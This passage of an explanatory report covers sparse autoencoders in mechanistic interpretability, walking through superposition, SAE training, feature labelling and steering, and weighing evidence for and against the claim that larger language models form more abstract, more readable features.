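# Do sparse-autoencoder features grow more abstract in larger language models, and does that make the models less opaque?

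## How sparse autoencoders read a language model, and what "abstract" means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its abilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts and no engineer sets by hand. The model is opaque in the sense that a person can look up every weight and still be unable to tell what the model computes or what it aims at. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to reduce this opacity by breaking networks into parts whose functions a person can recognise.

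A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the field's main tools, is a small second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature should stand for one concept, such as a place or a type of programming error. Some features seem abstract because they respond to the same idea in English and Chinese, or in a photograph and a sentence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that larger Claude models use more shared circuitry across languages. Larger models may therefore be easier to read than small ones in one respect, even though they are more complicated.

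### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which draw on the vectors at the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. Neither replaces the vector; both add to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector h at a given position changes at layer ℓ by

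h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions, which makes it the obvious place to observe the model's activity. An activation vector records that activity at one layer and one token. It is usually taken from the residual stream, though some studies use the outputs of the feed-forward block instead.

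### Why single neurons mislead

Neurons, the individual numbers that a feed-forward block computes, are poor units for reading a language model, though they are the natural choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns almost nothing from seeing that this neuron is active. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

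The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are almost at right angles, and a network can assign a feature to each. This causes interference: when one feature is active, others that point partly the same way appear faintly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them despite the interference. This worked because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a simple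 non-linear step called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can filter out the faint false signals. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proposes that a layer has far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. This would explain why a fairly small layer can express so much, and why its neurons seem to make no sense when read one at a time.

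Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without the mixing, and concluded that the approach does not work for language models. To see why, imagine one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely situations A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron that mixes two situations gives the lower loss, so training favours it, even though there is no superposition in this case.

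So the concepts, if they are there, have to lie along directions that span multiple neurons. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, gives the usual definition of this linear representation hypothesis, as the claim that the model encodes high-level concepts as linear directions in its activation space. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The model may detect a concept in any complicated way, and the hypothesis requires only that the concept, once detected, adds a fixed direction to the vector in proportion to its strength. The hypothesis is not settled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same, and some meaningful features seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. An SAE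 assumes the hypothesis, so it will return a list of directions even for activations that do not fit it.

### The autoencoder

If features are directions and few are active at once, finding them is a dictionary learning problem. The task is to find a large set of directions such that each observed vector is a weighted sum of a handful of them. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE, a rather weak method for this, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot use.

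The encoder half of an SAE takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_enc,i · x + b_i).

W_enc,i is a list of learned weights, the dot multiplies it with x entry by entry and adds up the products, and b_i is a learned offset which, when it is negative, makes a weak match count as no match. The decoder half then rebuilds the vector from these numbers:

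x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) W_dec,i.

Each W_dec,i is a direction in the model's activation space, and this direction is the feature. The whole set is the dictionary, and the number of features it has room for is its width. Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts only the SAE, so as to minimise, on average over a great many activation vectors, the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖W_dec,i‖.

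The squared term is the reconstruction error. The λ term penalizes feature activity, and the researcher chooses its strength. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every vector from thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing. The factor ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the feature's direction. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that without this factor, an SAE could shrink all its activations and lengthen its directions to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

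In a toy example with made-up numbers, the activation space has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "San Francisco" with direction (0, 1) and "source code" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). All three directions have length 1. The encoder weights equal the directions, every offset b_i is −0.5, and the decoder's b is zero. Suppose a token has the activation x = (3, 0.4).

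- "Bridge" gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.
- "San Francisco" gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0.
- "Source code" gets −1.8 − 0.32 − 0.5 = −2.62, which also becomes 0.

The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), the squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41, and the loss is 0.41 + 2.5λ. An SAE with the same directions and no offsets would activate "bridge" at 3 and "San Francisco" at 0.4, reconstruct the vector exactly, and have a loss of 3.4λ. The one-feature description has the lower loss when λ = 1 (2.91 versus 3.40), but the two-feature description does when λ = 0.1 (0.34 versus 0.66). So whether the token counts as "about" San Francisco depends partly on λ, which is a setting of the SAE and not of the language model.

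The same toy example shows interference. Suppose "bridge" is present at strength 2 and "source code" at strength 3. The vector is then (0.2, −2.4), and the SAE with offsets gives "source code" a value of 1.3 and misses "bridge". These errors arise because three features share two dimensions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, with few features active at a time, they should be rarer and smaller.

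Two variants of this design are common in the literature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted the TopK variant, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token. The JumpReLU variant of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each feature its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalizes the number of active features instead of their size. In the toy example, the offset that silenced "San Francisco" also cut "bridge" from 3 to 2.5. Both variants avoid this. With k = 1, or with a threshold of 0.5 and no offset, "bridge" stays at 3 and the squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.16.

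### How to judge a dictionary

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. L0 stayed below 300 in every SAE. The widest had room for 33,554,432 features, so at most about nine in every million were active on an average token.

Variance explained measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations. A dictionary that always returned the average activation vector would explain 0% of the variance, and a perfect one would explain 100%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65%, so the features leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

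A dictionary can have far fewer working features than its width suggests, because some features are dead, meaning that they never activate over a large sample of text. Templeton and Gao both used a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up about 2% of Templeton's dictionary of one million features, 35% of the one with four million and 65% of the one with 34 million, leaving the largest with roughly 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added an extra loss term, which reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

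### Labels and steering

Features have no names when training ends. A label is a short description that a language model writes after seeing the texts that activate a feature most. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) use a typical method in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. For each of 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small model, they collected the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly and asked GPT5-mini to describe concisely what the feature captures.

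*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) tests such labels by giving a language model only the label and having it predict how strongly the feature will activate on other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A label about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than the zero expected from random guessing. Both features were among the first five in the dictionary and were not selected as failures.

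A feature's label can be tested for specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, and for sensitivity, meaning how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade activating texts on a scale from 0 to 3. For the four features they examined this way, strong activations matched the labels well and weak ones less so. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept, and they note that the difficulty grows as features become more abstract. Gao and colleagues describe a label that earned a high score even though it was too general. The feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label covered every use of "stop".

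Steering tests a feature's label by changing the feature and observing the output. The researcher sets the feature's activation to a chosen value while the model runs, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. That is good evidence that the feature influences the output, and better evidence than any number of activating texts. But steering one feature can also change others, because their directions can overlap. Setting "source code" to 5 on the toy token (3, 0.4) gives (0, −3.6), which also removes the whole "bridge" component.

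### Three senses of "abstract"

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a system that only predicts tokens would form general concepts. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's best-known landmark, or in any of hundreds of languages. What follows in the text depends on the bridge and hardly at all on the wording, so a single internal representation for all these descriptions helps the model predict it. In this report, a feature is more abstract the more consistently it responds to a concept across the forms the concept can take. Those forms can vary in three ways.

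Abstraction across languages is the clearest kind. A feature has it if it fires on a sentence and on its translations. Abstraction between text and images applies to models that accept both, where a feature fires on a description of a thing and on a photograph of it. Templeton and colleagues found such features even though they trained their SAEs only on text. Abstraction from concrete case to idea is the hardest to define. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on code with a security flaw and on general discussion of security flaws.

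For languages and images, a convenient measure is the overlap between sets of active features (the Jaccard index, or intersection over union). It is the number of features active on both a text and its counterpart, divided by the number active on at least one of them. If an English sentence activates 100 features, its French translation activates 80, and 60 of these are shared, then 120 distinct features are active and the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Identical sets give 1, and sets with no features in common give 0. The same calculation works for a photograph and its caption.

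Cunningham and colleagues found features that fire only on full stops, on newlines or on the word "the". Features like these will turn up in any two texts that share a script or a layout, whatever the texts are about, so a raw overlap means little until one compares it with the overlap between unrelated texts. The overlap also depends on the settings of the SAE, even when the language model stays the same. In the toy example, with the offsets in place, the tokens at (3, 0) and (3, 0.4) both activate only "bridge", and the overlap is 1. Without the offsets, the second token also activates "San Francisco", and the overlap drops to ½.

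Feature overlap does not work as a measure of abstraction from a concrete case to a general idea. A translation has the same content as its original, so any difference in their features reflects a difference in form. But a faulty program and an essay about faulty programs also differ in content, so there is no particular amount of overlap to expect. Evidence for abstraction from case to idea comes mostly from inspecting features one by one, so it depends more on labels and on which features the researcher picks.

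### Model size, dictionary width and depth

In this literature, "larger" can refer to the size of the language model or to the width of the SAE's dictionary, which is the number of features the SAE can learn. Researchers can vary the two independently. They also choose the depth, meaning how far through the model's layers the SAE reads. Templeton and colleagues read the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues read GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through because they wanted a layer that had many features but did not yet specialise in predicting the next token. The main studies differ in model size, dictionary width and depth all at once.

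| Study | Language model | Where the SAE reads | Dictionary width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Its only feed-forward block | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet (size unpublished) | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million |
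| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Several sites after layers 9, 20 and 31 | About 131,000 |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | SmolLM2 | Feed-forward block, layer 27 | 36,864 |

These rows don't isolate the effect of model size. If the features of Claude 3 Sonnet look more abstract than those of a one-layer transformer, model size may be the reason, but Sonnet's dictionary is also hundreds of times wider and was trained on a different kind of activation. Giving every model a dictionary of the same width doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of active features, larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so an equal width puts the larger model at a disadvantage. But widening a dictionary can also split one general feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting).

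If features grow more abstract in larger models, those models might be less opaque, because a reader could understand one feature that covers a concept in forty languages instead of forty separate features. This depends on two claims, either of which could be false even if the other is true. The first is that abstraction rises with model size after controlling for dictionary width and depth. The second is that being able to name the concepts active inside a model brings a person closer to knowing what the model computes with them and what its goals are.

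## The view that larger models form more abstract, more readable concepts

Two Anthropic studies are the main reason to think that larger models have more abstract features and that this makes the features easier to interpret. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer language model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied nearly the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The small model's features mostly concern wording, such as a script, a file format, or a common word in a certain kind of text. Many of the large model's features concern a thing or an idea, and they respond to it in several languages or notations.

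### What the one-layer model's features respond to

The one-layer model had 512 neurons in its feed-forward block and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The feature is easy to understand, but it detects an alphabet, so it fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text about any subject. A feature that is abstract across languages would instead respond to a particular subject in any alphabet.

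Other features represent a word in a particular context. One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose makes "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely next, while a narrower one for machine-learning prose does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues found features that detect people only in very narrow contexts, and no clear equivalent of the emotion neurons that earlier researchers had reported in a model of text and images. Templeton and colleagues later mentioned features that predict biology nouns after "the", and wrote that the one-layer features showed "a very shallow knowledge of the world".

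Storing "the" a hundred times looks wasteful, but Bricken and colleagues offer an explanation. In a one-layer model, the effects of active features on the next-token scores roughly add up. Separate features for "the" and physics could therefore only raise the scores of words that usually follow "the" and words common in physics, while a feature for the combination can raise exactly the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text. The sparsity penalty may also favour such combinations, because one active feature is sparser than two, but Bricken and colleagues believe that the model itself uses them to some extent. If so, depth should matter, because a model with dozens of layers can keep "the" and physics separate in its middle layers and combine them later. Those middle layers would have less need of a feature for every combination, though this can't be tested on a one-layer model.

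### The bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues expected Sonnet's middle layer to hold deeper features, so they trained their three SAEs there, with room for about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They used text similar to Anthropic's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in the chat format of Sonnet's later training. A feature that works on images or chats therefore generalises beyond the SAE's training data.

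The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To see whether it depends on English, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on each sentence. Shared spelling can't explain this, since the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese sentences translate the bridge's name, and the Greek one translates it and also writes the English pronunciation in Greek letters. But Templeton and colleagues call this only a basic check. It covers one concept and a handful of sentences, and doesn't compare them with, say, the opening sentences of articles about other suspension bridges.

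The same dictionary shows how a reader might use such features together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features are:

- the bridge itself;
- the word "bridge" in several languages;
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate";
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again across languages;
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

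Three of the five are about a word or phrase and two are about things in the world, and a person can read all of them without seeing the original text.

The grades that Claude 3 Opus gave to four of Sonnet's labels, described in the previous section, rest on about 1,000 activating examples for each feature. A grade of 0 meant that the label had nothing to do with the context, 1 that it was only vaguely related or related to text away from the highlighted words, 2 that it loosely fitted the highlighted words, and 3 that it fitted them cleanly. Weak activations scored lower, but they may reflect a distant relation to the concept as well as noise. For example, a feature for transport infrastructure fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for certain parts. Templeton and colleagues picked these four features because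 they were easy to interpret, so the grades don't show how well a typical label fits.

### Errors and addition in code

Templeton and colleagues used code as a stricter test of abstraction, because it is clear whether a program is correct. They wrote a short Python function that adds two numbers and misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". One feature in the smallest dictionary fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It also fired on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language that looks very different from the other two. It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it doesn't detect typing errors in general. But it did fire on division by zero, a call with an invalid argument, a write to a null pointer and the false assertion that 1 equals 2, mistakes that have almost no characters in common.

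Steering the feature also changed what the model wrote. With the feature set to three times its maximum, Sonnet responded to a correct program with an invented error message. With the feature set to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet ignored the misspelling and gave the answer that the correct program would have produced. When the researchers also added a Python prompt marker, which invites a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function without the mistake. They warn that this last result depends on the details of the prompt. They also suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error, so this feature doesn't cover the whole concept of a bug.

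Another feature tracks addition, and it responds to more than the wording of the code. It fires on the name of a function that adds, but not on the same name when the function multiplies. In a harder test, a program defined "foo" to add and "goo" to multiply, and then defined "bar" to call one of them. The feature fired on "bar" when it called "foo", although the definition of "bar" contains no plus sign, and did not fire when "bar" called "goo". Both programs contained an addition function, so the presence of addition alone can't explain the difference. When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature on while Sonnet worked out the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

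These results are the best evidence for the view, but there are few of them. Templeton and colleagues found that many of the features for basic Python syntax carry over to similar languages such as Java but not to distant ones such as Haskell. They guessed that more abstract features would span more languages, but said the error feature was the only concrete example they had found so far. The addition examples are all in Python. The researchers were looking through millions of features mostly by hand, so their one example doesn't show whether such features are rare or typical in a large model.

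### Features taken at random, and features that matter

Templeton and colleagues also put 100 random features and 100 random neurons through the same kind of prediction test that Cunningham and colleagues used, with Claude 3 Opus as both labeller and predictor. The features scored significantly higher on average. Most features also don't simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

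This is good evidence that SAE features are a better way to read Sonnet than neurons. It doesn't show that Sonnet is easier to read than a smaller model, because the features and neurons both come from Sonnet. It doesn't measure abstraction either, because a feature can be easy to explain and predict without being abstract. For example, Sonnet has a feature that fires only on "be" in phrases such as "want to be".

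That feature appears in an experiment on which features affect an answer. Sonnet was told that John said "I want to be alone right now" and had to complete "John feels". Templeton and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much this reduced the preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effect represent sadness and a wish to be alone. The features with the highest average activation include the one for "be" and another for the word "alone". In this case the more abstract features had more effect on the answer, although not all of them were among the most active.

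A longer chain of inference gave a similar result. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the five features with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" represent Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. A reader could guess much of the reasoning from this list alone. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, so a reader who looked only at the most active features would have missed both. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect, and features for rivalry took their place. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same method found mainly features of the input's wording or of the output, without visible intermediate steps.

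Features with related meanings also tend to point in similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, lie near the bridge feature, while those for Lake Tahoe and for tourist attractions in other countries lie further away. (A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becomes eleven in the largest.) Templeton and colleagues found clusters for particular diseases, vaccines and organ systems around an immunology feature, with legal and social immunity some distance away. Someone who understands one feature can therefore roughly guess what its neighbours represent.

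### From shared features to less reading

An argument from these findings to the conclusion that larger models are less opaque has four steps:

1. A larger model has more layers and more capacity, so it can detect what different expressions of an idea have in common.
2. It then needs one feature for the idea, where a smaller model stores one for each form of expression.
3. A person needs less time to label and check a dictionary that covers the same ideas with fewer features.
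4. So for the same effort, the person understands more of the larger model.

Sharing features across languages could reduce the number of labels a reader has to learn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 concepts in 10 languages. If it stores them separately, it needs 10,000 features. If it shares them all, it needs 1,000 features for the concepts and 10 more to mark the language, so a reader has 1,010 labels to learn instead of 10,000. If it shares only half the concepts, it needs 500 features for those, 5,000 for the other half and 10 markers, so a reader has 5,510 labels to learn, about 45% fewer than with no sharing.

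The weak point in the argument is that the example keeps the number of concepts fixed, although larger models represent more of them. A larger model that shares all of its 10,000 concepts needs 10,010 features, slightly more than a small model that has 1,000 concepts and shares none. If the larger model shares only half its concepts, it needs as many features as the small model once it has about 1,800 concepts. So sharing shortens the whole dictionary only if it grows faster than the number of concepts.

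Someone who holds the view can answer that we should count labels per concept rather than the total. In the example with 10,000 shared concepts, a reader still learns one label per concept instead of ten. This answer is good if the reader has a particular question, such as whether the model represents bugs in code, but weaker if the reader wants to rule something out, because that requires going through the whole dictionary.

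Shared features also have benefits that the count doesn't measure. Someone who has checked a shared feature on English text has some reason to trust it on Vietnamese text they can't read, and can steer it in both languages at once. Templeton and colleagues suggest a further benefit for safety, citing the security-flaw feature, which fires on both discussion and code. Setting this feature to five times its maximum led Sonnet to write a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. If features generalise in this way, an SAE whose training text only discusses a danger might still yield a feature that fires on a real case. That would be useful because the dangers people most want to catch may be widely discussed but have no examples yet. Templeton and colleagues call these observations very preliminary and warn against inferring too much from them.

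However, abstraction makes the third step harder. Bricken and colleagues could test the Arabic feature against a list of characters. Templeton and colleagues found that this technique doesn't work for abstract features, so they needed a language model as a grader. A dictionary with a tenth as many features takes more than a tenth of the work if checking each one requires a judgement about meaning. The reader also learns less each time a broad feature fires. The error feature shows that something is wrong with a program but not what is wrong, so the reader has to find that in other features, if the dictionary has them.

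### Who claims that size makes models easier to read

The sources that best support the argument's first two steps don't draw its conclusion. Templeton and colleagues list "highly abstract" features among their key results and say that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models. Neither claim implies that a larger model is easier to read than a small one. In their limitations section, they suspect that models spread single features over several layers, which makes the features harder to extract, and that this problem gets worse with scale. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it probably has fewer "true features" than a larger model, so a small dictionary that takes little compute to train might capture them all.

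Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) is the clearest statement that larger models share more features across languages. It reports that the proportion of features common to several languages is over twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Anthropic takes this as evidence of a shared abstract space in which the model can work before translating into a particular language, and concludes that the model can learn something in one language and use it in another. The article doesn't claim that this sharing makes the model easier to interpret. It reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

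Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes only part of this claim in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He says that SAEs found far subtler concepts than those of the single-layer network, such as "genres of music that express discontent". But he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and that bigger models are "more complicated still". He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, which would make little sense if models became more readable as they became more intelligent. He expects interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems within 5 to 10 years because of progress in the methods. He also says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Sonnet, but that is roughly the width of the largest dictionary, most of whose features were dead.

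Some readers of Anthropic's research go a little further. *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, one reader's summary of a discussion among the researchers, treats features that work across languages and images as a sign of "deeper understanding" in the model. Even this claim is about what the model understands, not how readable it is, and the summary adds that the engineering becomes harder as models grow.

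The full claim is closer to an idea associated with Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered mechanistic interpretability. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* discusses a diagram from a post about his views. In the diagram, simple models are fairly easy to read, models of middling ability form confused abstractions, and more capable models form "crisp abstractions" that people can follow again. The Sonnet features could be the beginning of this return to readability. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that he wasn't convinced the pattern holds in language, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The other person in the exchange suggested that language models might still be in the valley of confused abstractions. This answer weakens the idea, because unless someone says where the valley ends, it can explain away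 any difficulty in interpreting a large model.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* claims that models get easier to read as they grow, but only if they are trained by the company's own method. Guide Labs describes the standard expectation for ordinary models as getting harder to read with scale, because a larger model packs more features into the same space. The post promotes the company's method, so the claim that its models get easier to read needs independent confirmation.

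### One small model and one large one

The comparison between the one-layer model and Sonnet is uncontrolled. The two studies used different dictionary widths and kinds of activation, and they read very different places in the network. A one-layer model's only feed-forward block is also its last, so every feature in it acts almost directly on the next token, and a feature for "the" in mathematics makes sense there. Templeton and colleagues read Sonnet halfway through, where features can still act through many later layers. Features from a late layer of Sonnet might look more like the one-layer model's, or features from the middle of a modest-sized model might look more like Sonnet's.

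The researchers also chose their examples differently. Bricken and colleagues say they picked features for detailed analysis that were easy to analyse, and that others, such as one for text about fantasy games, would have been difficult to test in the same way. By 2024, Claude 3 Opus could grade texts by meaning, so researchers could present more abstract features with some confidence. Part of the difference between the two sets of examples therefore reflects what researchers could check at the time. The one-layer model also had some features that weren't shallow, including ones for Canada, for Africa, and for Israel and Palestine that predicted place names where the grammar called for them, and one for ordinary text encoded in base64, which represents data as strings of letters and digits.

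Studies that compare a range of models have more mixed results, although they don't use SAEs. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, tracked neurons that behave alike in independently trained models, including language models with 30 billion parameters and vision models with 5 billion. In larger models, these neurons were more numerous and responded more selectively to single concepts, which supports the view that larger models form cleaner concepts. But they also made up a smaller share of all neurons, and the others didn't become more selective. A selective neuron isn't necessarily abstract, since it may respond to a concept only in English.

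*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports an experiment that measured how easily people could interpret nine image models. Neither model size nor training set size had an effect. None of the nine was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network almost ten years older, and the newest models seemed harder.

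## The view that the dictionary and its labels create much of the abstraction

Researchers choose the text, the SAE and the model that labels the features. Sceptics argue that these choices can make features look tidy and abstract even if the language model under study has no such concepts. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which replacing one part of the process with random numbers hardly changed the usual scores.

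### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied SAEs to open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to randomized copies of them. In one copy, they redrew every weight at random, keeping only the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained token vectors at the model's input and output and redrew the rest. A third copy used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated.

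They trained SAEs on each version and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activate the feature. The score is the chance that Llama rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the largest model they tested, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random versions about as well as those of the trained model.

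The text itself may explain much of this. Language is sparse, meaning that any particular word or topic appears rarely, and a random network largely preserves this sparseness. Suppose an input vector is the sum of two directions, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Any weight matrix W, even a random one, turns it into Wx = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂), which is again a sum of two directions that an SAE can look for. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can also make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more. They also point out that results differed for chess, where earlier researchers found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, so an SAE may not be able to find it from the sparseness of the data alone.

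These results concern how readable features are, not how abstract they are. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured each feature's token entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the feature's activation that falls on a given token. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has ln 8, about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise, so their features mostly fired on one word or a few. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature that fires on unrelated words also scores high, as did the control. But the random models did not reproduce the trained models' move away from single words, and of these results, this one comes closest to measuring abstraction. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find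 more in trained models than in random ones.

### What the labels leave untested

Label tests also have a limitation that matters most for abstract features. Templeton and colleagues could grade the specificity (precision) of their showcase features but had trouble measuring sensitivity (recall), and a feature can have one without the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 passages in a collection of 100,000 involve deception. A feature fires on 200 passages, 180 of which involve deception. Its specificity is 90%, so the label "deception" looks excellent to anyone who checks the passages where it fires. Its sensitivity is only 18%, because it misses the other 820 passages that involve deception. When the feature does not fire, the chance that a passage involves deception falls only from 1% to about 0.8%, so a reader can infer almost nothing from that.

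A researcher can measure the sensitivity of an Arabic-script feature using only a list of characters. To do the same for deception, the researcher must find the deceptive passages without relying on the feature, including those that never use a word like "lie", and decide which borderline cases count. The problem that Templeton and colleagues describe therefore gets worse as features become more abstract. An abstract label covers more forms of a concept, and the feature might fail to fire on any of them.

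The usual way of labelling features tends to overstate how general they are. The labeller sees only the passages that activate a feature most, often 15 or 20 of them. If all 15 are confessions in crime novels, "characters admitting a lie" fits them, but so do "lying" and "dishonesty". The sample can't rule out the broader labels because it omits dishonest passages that don't activate the feature. It also omits passages that activate the feature weakly, where the pattern is less clear.

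Testing a label on new passages may not reveal that it is too broad. In a typical test, a judge sees 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that don't. If one passage in 1,000 involves dishonesty, the chance that the 50 random passages include even one is about 5%. A label that is far too broad therefore passes as easily as an accurate one. A better test would include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Gao and colleagues' overly broad label for "stop" is a small example of this error. A label that is accurate for English text can also fail for Serbian.

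Choosing which features to show adds a further bias. Templeton and colleagues illustrate features with passages from the 20 that activate each one most strongly, although they also offer a larger random sample. Their four hand-picked features show that interpretable features exist, but not how common they are or whether they are more common in larger models.

### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues scrambled the language model, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scrambled only the SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Weak results on practical tasks had already raised doubts about SAEs, and the paper tested whether the standard scores could distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. It used activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries with 73,728 features.

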